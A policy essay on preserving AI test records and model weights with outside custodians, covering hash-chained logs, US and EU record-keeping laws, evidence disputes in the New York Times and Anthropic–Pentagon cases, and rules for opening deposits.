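A complete record of one test run can still mislead if the developer chose which run to keep. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model scores 20 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. It runs the test five times and gets 17, 22, 19, 24 and 21. The average is 20.6, but if the developer reports only the first run, it can release the model without the safeguards.

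Registering the evaluation plan with the custodian beforehand makes it harder for a developer to omit runs. If the developer has said that it will run a test five times and use the average, the custodian can easily see when it submits only one run. In 2005, leading medical journals adopted a similar rule and began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. If the plan has to change, for example because a question turns out to be faulty, the developer should add a dated amendment and leave the original plan as it was.

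An append-only log makes it possible to detect whether anyone has altered the plan or the results later. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to an early entry changes every later hash. A toy version of a hash shows the principle. Multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits:

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
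| 1. Plan: 5 runs | 3 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 05 |
| 2. First run: score 17 | 3 × 5 + 17 = 32 | 32 |
| 3. Second run: score 22 | 3 × 32 + 22 = 118 | 18 |

The developer sends the last hash, 18, to the custodian. Months later, someone at the company changes the plan from five runs to one. The first hash becomes 01, the second 20 and the third 82, which does not match the custodian's 18. With this toy rule, that person could hide the change by also changing the score from 22 to 58, which brings the last hash back to 18. With a real hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a change.

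If the developer has the only copy of the hash chain, it can alter an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on without being detected. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash to an outside party regularly, perhaps every evening, and that party has to record when it arrived. Changes made to an entry before its hash is sent will still leave no trace.

A test that nobody enters in the log leaves no trace either. The developer could run the test ten times in private, adjust the model's instructions until the score looked good, and only then register a plan, and the log would still be intact. A similar gap has been large among American stockbrokers, who must archive their business messages in a form that reveals or prevents tampering. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion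 against 16 Wall Street firms whose employees had discussed business in unarchived messages on their personal phones.

Developers can reduce the number of tests missing from the log by having the test machines record each test automatically, before anyone has seen the score. An auditor can compare the log with the records of computing use and ask about any large block of chip time that matches no entry. Outside testers can send their own entries directly to the custodian. These measures would not reliably catch a small test on a spare machine, so a scheme would also need signed statements and protection for employees who report missing tests.

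### What the law requires today

New York briefly adopted almost exactly the rule a later investigator would want. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. But this version left the records with the developer, and it gave state officials an express right to see the developer's safety protocol but not the test records.

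The governor signed that version in December 2025, but changes already negotiated with lawmakers became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article and removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough to repeat the tests. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement covers what was redacted from the summaries, but not the prompts, raw outputs and failed runs, which were never in them.

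New York could restore some of what it removed without a new law, because the amendment lets the office that enforces it consider additional reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, when the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act.

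California's SB 53 has nearly the same rules on summaries, redactions and five-year retention (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). In both states, developers also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither law gives officials a specific right to inspect the unredacted information, so they would have to rely on their general investigative powers.

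In July 2026, Illinois went further and became the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", so an auditor could read every test log without keeping a copy of any. The developer keeps the full audit report, and state officials receive a redacted copy.

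The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test their models, and the results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, on request (Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the text). Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

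The AI Act also contains the closest arrangement to an outside holder, but it applies only to developers based outside the EU. Such a developer must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The copy would be useful if the developer stopped responding to the authorities. But the developer chooses and instructs the representative, and the copy need not include raw logs.

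| Law or code | What someone must keep | For how long | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California | The unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | No specific right for officials |
| Illinois | The same, and the full audit report | 5 years; for the audit report, the time in use plus 5 years | The auditor, on the developer's terms; officials, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of training, tests and results | 10 years for the representative's copy | The AI Office on request; national authorities |
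| EU code of practice | Detailed records of safety and risk management | At least 10 years | The AI Office, for the documentation the act requires |

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments hold some of this information themselves. Developers would register each frontier model before release, along with the methods and results of its tests, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would be confidential and is meant to hold the minimum a regulator needs. It would not replace a full record, but it would put a dated account of the tests outside the developer's control. To preserve that account, each update should add to the old entry rather than overwrite it.

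### Why the SEC stopped insisting on a third party

For 25 years, the SEC required some brokers to have something close to an outside key holder. Its 1997 rules required brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could erase or overwrite. A broker that kept records only electronically also had to appoint an outside firm that could download them and that promised the SEC in writing to supply them if the broker did not.

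In October 2022 the SEC relaxed both rules. A broker may now use ordinary storage if the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to recreate the original record. The broker may also appoint one of its own executives in place of the outside firm.

Brokers had complained about the cost of the outside firm and, above all, about security. In the 1990s the records might be stored on separate optical disks. By 2022 they were usually part of systems connected to the rest of the company, so an outsider who could download them at any time was also a possible way in for hackers. The SEC accepted that a senior executive with the right access could take the outside firm's place, but let brokers keep the firm if they preferred.

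This counts against giving a custodian a permanent login to a developer's systems, but less against a deposit, because the developer can send copies to the custodian without giving it access to those systems. An executive also cannot replace a custodian if the company has collapsed or the executive is under investigation. The SEC could take the risk partly because brokers already face routine inspections, which no US regulator yet carries out at AI developers.

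### The evidence in the New York Times case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to train models. The dispute over evidence shows the risks of leaving the files with the developer and of a court ordering a developer to keep too much.

OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results that the experts had saved on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and many of the file names. The lawyers told the court that they could no longer use the data to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. The experts had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change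 that the newspapers had requested.

The investigators' own work disappeared but the training data survived, so a hash of that data held by a custodian would not have prevented the loss. People who examine a model or its logs on the developer's premises need somewhere else to save their results, and the developer can fairly ask to check those results for secrets before they are taken off the premises.

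The second dispute was about users' conversations. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. The newspapers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying were especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete.

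OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and some had deliberately deleted those conversations. The order did not affect business customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan or those whose contracts barred it from storing their data. OpenAI put the preserved logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. A district judge upheld the order in June.

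OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement that the magistrate judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The parties then disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The magistrate judge ordered it to do so, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

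The newspapers' suspicion was reasonable, but an order to keep everything was a crude response. If OpenAI had been required from the start to set aside a small random sample of conversations each month, with names removed and a fixed deletion date, the court might not have needed to suspend deletion for so many people. A sample would work well for a copyright case, which depends on how often something happened, but poorly for an accident investigation, because it would probably not include the one conversation that mattered.

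### What makes the records dangerous

Evaluation records contain fewer personal disclosures than user logs because testers write most of the prompts, but they carry other risks. To find out how much a model knows about making a weapon, testers may switch off its safety filters and ask for detailed instructions. If the model is capable, the raw outputs then include some of the most dangerous text it has produced, already sorted by subject and graded for accuracy. A thief can use this text without the chips needed to run stolen weights.

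Training logs mostly endanger the developer, because they would show a competitor which methods failed as well as which worked.

The test questions are a secret too, often the tester's and not the developer's. If they get into the data for a later model, the model can memorise the answers, and its score rises without any gain in ability. Suppose a model can really solve 40 percent of a 500-question test, but has memorised the answers to 100 of the questions:

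(100 + 0.40 × 400) ÷ 500 = 0.52, or 52 percent

If a model has trained on a test of dangerous knowledge, the resulting false alarm would be a nuisance, but training on a test of whether it behaves safely could hide a real problem. Some testers put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can find the file and remove it from their training data. This works when developers are honest and remember to search for the string.

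An evaluation record can contain information that the developer and the evaluator keep secret from each other. If a government institute tests a company's model, the deposit should have two separately locked parts, one for the developer's settings and scaffolding and one for the institute's questions. The model's answers have to be stored with the questions, since a reader can often guess the question from a detailed answer.

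Sharing the records between authorities adds to the danger. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. That is sensible for summaries and would save developers from sending the same report many times, but raw outputs about weapons are too dangerous to copy so widely.

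### Full records, redacted records or hashes

A full deposit lets investigators check all the training logs and evaluation records, even if the developer has closed. They can rescore old answers, look for behaviour that nobody was testing for, and count the failed runs. A full deposit would also do more harm than a smaller one if it leaked.

Redaction lowers that risk, but the developer usually decides what to remove, and the dangerous answers it has the best reason to hide also determine the score. The developer can make its redactions checkable by hashing each transcript separately and leaving the hash where the transcript was. If a court later orders it to produce transcript 212, anyone can check the transcript against the hash to confirm that it is the original. A hash alone may not hide a short item. If the item is the answer to a multiple-choice question, a reader can hash A, B, C and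 D and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each item before hashing it prevents this, provided the developer keeps the numbers secret and saves them for later checks.

Depositing only hashes would have exposed the altered plan in the three-entry log, but hashes cannot restore lost records or weights. The law could partly make up for this by letting a court assume that a record was unfavorable to the developer if its hash is registered and the developer fails to produce it, though this would do little to deter a bankrupt developer.

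The parts of a record differ so much in danger and in usefulness that no single form of deposit suits them all. A reasonable division would be:

| Part of the record | What to deposit |
|---|---|
| Test plan, settings, number of attempts, scores, list of failed runs | A readable copy |
| Ordinary transcripts, scaffolding and scoring code | An encrypted copy |
| Hazardous answers and secret test questions | An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive, with the tester's consent needed to open it while the tester exists |
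| Users' conversations | Nothing routinely; after an incident, only the relevant ones, with a date for erasing them |
| Training log | Daily hashes and a readable summary, while the full log stays with the developer |

The training log is the hardest record to find a suitable place to keep. It is full of trade secrets and enormous if it includes the training data, and most investigations will need only a small part of it, such as the week in which a model developed an unwanted behavior. Daily hashes would let investigators request only that week's entries and confirm that nobody had rewritten them. If the developer got into financial trouble, it could move the log, without the training data, to the outside vault that holds the sealed copy of its weights.

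## Who may open a deposit, and who watches the custodian?

Encryption and split keys protect well against thieves, but less well against a government that can order the key holders to cooperate or a custodian whose new owner wants the files. Protection against those threats has to come from the choice of custodian and the rules for opening a deposit.

### Four kinds of custodian

| Custodian | Who pays | Who can compel it | What it could gain by misuse | If it fails or someone buys it |
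|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers | The president, Congress and the courts | A working model for spying or cyberattacks | Nobody can buy it, but Congress can close it or move its files |
| Private escrow firm | Developers or beneficiaries | Any court or agency with power over it | Money from a competitor or foreign buyer | A new owner gets the vault |
| Non-profit or evaluator | Donors, or developers that pay for tests | The same courts and agencies | Unauthorised research, or an edge in selling tests | Another organisation must take over |
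| International body | Member states | Its members jointly, and in practice its host country | A copy for a member's intelligence service | Members can leave or stop paying |

A government agency could most easily pay for guards, vet its staff and stay open for decades, but it also has the most use for the contents. A model that finds software flaws would help an intelligence service break into foreign networks, and the officials who wanted it would work for the same president as those guarding it. A federal court would be more independent because the president cannot dismiss its judges. Courts already store sealed evidence, and some have secure rooms for classified material, but a court would have to hire engineers to look after a model and run it.

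A private custodian depends on whoever pays its fees. If developers can choose their custodian, a firm that inspects deposits strictly may lose business to one that doesn't, so a regulator should collect the fees and assign the custodian. A custodian may also sell its escrow business. Iron Mountain, which ICANN hired in 2007 to hold domain records, sold its escrow business to NCC in 2021. A custodian of weights should need the regulator's consent to sell its business, and developers should be able to move their deposits before the sale is completed.

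Unlike an ordinary escrow firm, an evaluator has engineers who can run a frontier model. But its income may come from the developers it tests, and its researchers would be tempted to try unauthorised experiments, especially those that might be valuable.

US law allows the president to give an international organisation immunity from searches and protect its archives, so a prosecutor could not simply subpoena a deposit from it. Immunity does not stop spying by the host country or by staff who report to their own governments.

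Dividing the job would be safer. A private firm could store the encrypted file while a court, a non-profit and an international body each held a share of the key, with any two shares enough to open it. The US government could still order the court and the non-profit to hand over their shares. Placing two of the three shareholders outside US jurisdiction would prevent that, but Congress would be unlikely to accept this for American models. Splitting the key would at least force the government to approach two organisations with separate lawyers, which makes secret access harder.

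### What the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military use of Claude partly tested the fear that a state would use a deposit for its own ends. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

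In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the military, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the company's restrictions on its use. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

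The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that claimed a say over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He added that, during active military operations, the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in the military's systems. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier's control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain what it can rely on.

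Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and that it could not see, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts ruled in opposite ways on these events. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the official justification was a four-page memo and that the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. She also noted that Michael had e-mailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

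In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the request.

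The dispute is weaker evidence than it may seem that the government would force open a deposit. Claude was already running on systems used by the Pentagon, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions, so the Pentagon could have ignored them. Instead it asked for new terms and began removing Claude when it did not get them. But at one meeting Hegseth threatened both to exclude the company as a danger and to compel its services as essential. An official considering both would probably also ask whether he could open a deposit, if one existed.

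A deposit would have met only some of the Pentagon's needs. The majority wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and a deposited model never changes. The Pentagon wanted each new version, which requires the developer's cooperation. But a six-month-old model might be good enough for a single task, such as finding flaws in a foreign network.

The timing of the case is more worrying for escrow. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It later held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since raised its objections with the Pentagon without success.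 A company can win back business after a late ruling, but a court can't undo the copying of a model. The case took 206 days from designation to judgment, while a two-terabyte checkpoint takes less than half an hour to copy over a fast connection.

### Three events that might open a deposit

A workable law would set different rules for accidents, insolvency and national security:

| | Serious accident | Developer's insolvency | National-security demand |
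|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge | The bankruptcy judge | Judges cleared to see secret evidence |
| Proof | Deaths or losses above a set figure, and logs showing the model was in use | A bankruptcy filing, or 14 days without service | A specific threat, and reasons why the developer cannot help |
| Speed | A freeze within a day, access after two weeks | Release after about a month | A ruling within three days |
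| Notice and appeal | The developer can contest the scope | The developer, creditors, customers and regulator can object | The developer's cleared lawyers take part, and access waits for one fast appeal |
| Access | Inspection and test runs on the custodian's machine | A full copy, but only for a licensed operator | Test runs on the custodian's machine |

Suppose an AI agent that manages part of a power grid cuts off the electricity and eleven hospital patients die. The next day, a judge orders the custodian to keep every version of the model it holds and the developer to save its logs. Two weeks later, the investigators show that the agent was controlling the grid at the time, but they do not have to show that it was at fault. The developer can ask the judge to exclude a competitor's engineers, but cannot reopen whether the accident was serious. The investigators then run the model, inspect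 its internal calculations, and leave with their results.

Insolvency does not by itself give anyone a reason to look at the weights. The custodian should keep them, and the developer should pay for this in advance because it will not have the money once it is bankrupt. At the earlier estimate of $200,000 a year for its share of the guards, ten years would cost $2 million. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops others from seizing the company's property, so a judge would have to decide whether the deposit belongs to the company's creditors before a customer could get a running copy. The customer would also need a licence to use it. If someone buys the company, the buyer should take over the developer's duties to the custodian.

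For national-security demands, the United States has a court that reviews secret requests for surveillance. It usually hears only from the government's side. An escrow law should require the developer's lawyers to attend too, which is practical because a developer can obtain a security clearance, and Anthropic had one at the Top Secret level. Three days should be acceptable even in an emergency, because the developer still has the model and can usually run an urgent test itself the same day.

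If the government wants a model for its own operations, it should have to buy it or openly use whatever powers it has to compel a sale. The extent of those powers is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that it depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An escrow law that let officials take a copy would let them get the model without settling how far those powers extend.

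### How a vague condition fails

Suppose the custodian must open a deposit when the model "causes serious harm". If a judge requires proof that the model caused the harm, the deposit may stay closed until after a trial, when investigating has little purpose.

If a credible allegation is enough, the deposit may hardly ever be closed. For a model with 100 million users, if one in a million makes such an allegation each year:

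100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 openings a year

If each opening lasted one day and none overlapped, the weights would be exposed for 27 percent of the year, compared with the earlier figure of 0.4 percent for one short investigation a decade.

The Anthropic rulings show how much can depend on a few words. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not the open enforcement of a contract. A condition such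 as "when necessary for national security" would invite the same argument, and judges tend to defer to the government on such questions.

### Watching the custodian

The custodian should never decide whether a release condition has occurred. Like the key holders, it should act only on an order that it has checked with the court.

Key holders can also watch the custodian. If each keeps its own log of the key shares it has released, an auditor can compare those logs with the custodian's record of openings. The developer's staff could inspect the seals twice a year, and the custodian could publish how often it opens deposits, with a delay for secret cases. Once a year the auditor should send the custodian a forged court order to test whether it would start to comply, which an inspection of the locks would not reveal.

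A secret order may forbid the custodian to tell anyone about it. The law should still let the custodian tell a named judge or inspector, so that someone outside the agency making the demand always knows about the order.

### Objections under the US Constitution

A developer could argue that a compulsory deposit takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, which the agency could use when assessing competitors' products. The Court said this use could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data under a legal promise of confidentiality. It was not a taking if the law already provided for the use when Monsanto submitted the data, because Monsanto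 had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

Congress could therefore reduce the risk by fixing the release conditions before the first deposit. If a later Congress let more people open old deposits, developers would have a much stronger claim for compensation, possibly billions of dollars.

Developers would probably also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without paying for it, even as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous, so a court might have to decide which a frontier model resembles more. A developer also keeps its model, whereas the growers lost the raisins they surrendered.

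The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is a reason to leave files with the developer. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep copies of customers' cheques, since officials still needed legal process to see them. But in 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City rule requiring Airbnb to hand over data about its hosts every month, because it was probably unconstitutional.

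Escrow falls between these cases, because the file leaves the developer but officials cannot read it. A hearing before each release would make escrow easier to defend. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court held that hotels must have a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they give police their guest lists. S. 2938 would be harder to defend because it requires only the department's own request.

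Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unsettled whether weights are protected speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People do not write weights by hand and cannot read them as they read code, which weakens the comparison with source code. A sealed deposit also places no limit on what a developer may publish.

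The objection is stronger if a developer must wait for a regulator to accept the deposit before releasing a model, because the deposit then works like a licence to publish. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they want to block a film. A similar rule could let the developer release the model if the regulator does not reject the deposit within ten days.

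Judge Lin's ruling rested on a different free-speech rule, which forbids the government to punish its critics. That rule would also forbid the government to open a developer's deposit as punishment for criticism, whether or not weights count as speech. But the developer would have to prove that motive, and the Washington court was not persuaded that the government had acted from it.

### Export rules and foreign custodians

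The order behind the June 2026 suspension required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Under such an order, even a custodian in Virginia might need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff could handle the weights, and a French accident investigator might need one to run a test.

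A custodian in Switzerland could perhaps store an encrypted copy without a US export licence. US regulations generally do not treat sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export if nobody there can decrypt it, but this exception excludes storage in some countries, including China and Russia. The exception would no longer apply once the custodian received the key. It is less clear how regulators would treat one share of a key. The US government can also impose stricter terms on a particular model, as it did in June.

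A foreign beneficiary should therefore obtain the export licence when the developer makes the deposit. Otherwise the release condition might be met while US law still forbids the custodian to release the deposit.

### A test borrowed from identity escrow

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) proposes a test for when escrow is justified. It describes a Chinese system that links each AI agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to the businesses the agent deals with. The police ministry holds the person's identity, and another state body holds the link to the agent. A legal authority can identify the person behind an agent only by compelling both bodies to disclose what they hold.

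The test comes from the legal principle of proportionality. A measure must have a proper purpose and be suited to it, intrude no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify the intrusion. To choose a design, He and colleagues ask whether private companies or the state are the greater threat to the person whose identity is at stake. Escrow with the state can protect that person if the greater threat is companies, but people should keep control of their own credentials if it is the state. The choice can also depend on how serious the legal consequences are and whether courts can restrain the holder. Where companies are the main threat but courts cannot restrain the holder, He and colleagues advise "do not deploy escrow here".

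Several people who helped write the paper work for organisations involved in running the system. The paper leaves open whether China passes the test. It acknowledges the main weakness, which is that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. The division mainly ensures that doing so leaves a record at each agency.

The requirement to use the least intrusive method applies well to weights. A regulator would have to explain why a hash, a test on the developer's machines or a sealed drive at its offices would not be enough. The condition about courts also applies, but the United States meets it only in part, since one court stopped the government and another let it proceed. That is a reason to write strict release conditions into the escrow law itself rather than rely on general national-security law.

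The choice between companies and the state applies less well to model weights than to identity escrow. Identity escrow mainly endangers the person whose name is revealed, whereas leaked weights may harm hospitals or banks that had no part in the arrangement. The developer is also a powerful company whose conduct the deposit is meant to check, so its wish to keep control should count for less than a private person's wish for anonymity. Even good courts cannot make up for a badly guarded vault, because a thief can take the weights without a court order.

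Splitting a key mathematically is also more practical for weights. He and colleagues cite the burden of managing keys for a whole country as a drawback of that approach, but a custodian with a hundred deposits a year would not have that problem.

### The case for taking evidence out of the developer's hands

The dangers described so far have to be compared with those of leaving the developer in sole control of the evidence. After a serious accident, the company facing the largest claims would decide which checkpoint to produce, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

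Under federal rules in force since 2015, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic files were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A developer that carelessly overwrote a checkpoint could face only milder measures. For that instruction, victims would have to prove intent using records that the developer also controls.

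The Anthropic dispute also offers some support for outside custody. Anthropic said it could not alter a deployed model, and Judge Lin accepted this because no one challenged it. The appeals court worried about what the company might train into the next version. If a custodian had kept a sealed copy of each version Anthropic delivered, a court's expert could have given the old and new models the same military tasks and looked for added restrictions. The Pentagon would gain only a little, because it tests new versions before using them. The patients' families in the power-grid example would gain much more, because they would have no earlier tests of their own and no copy of the model.
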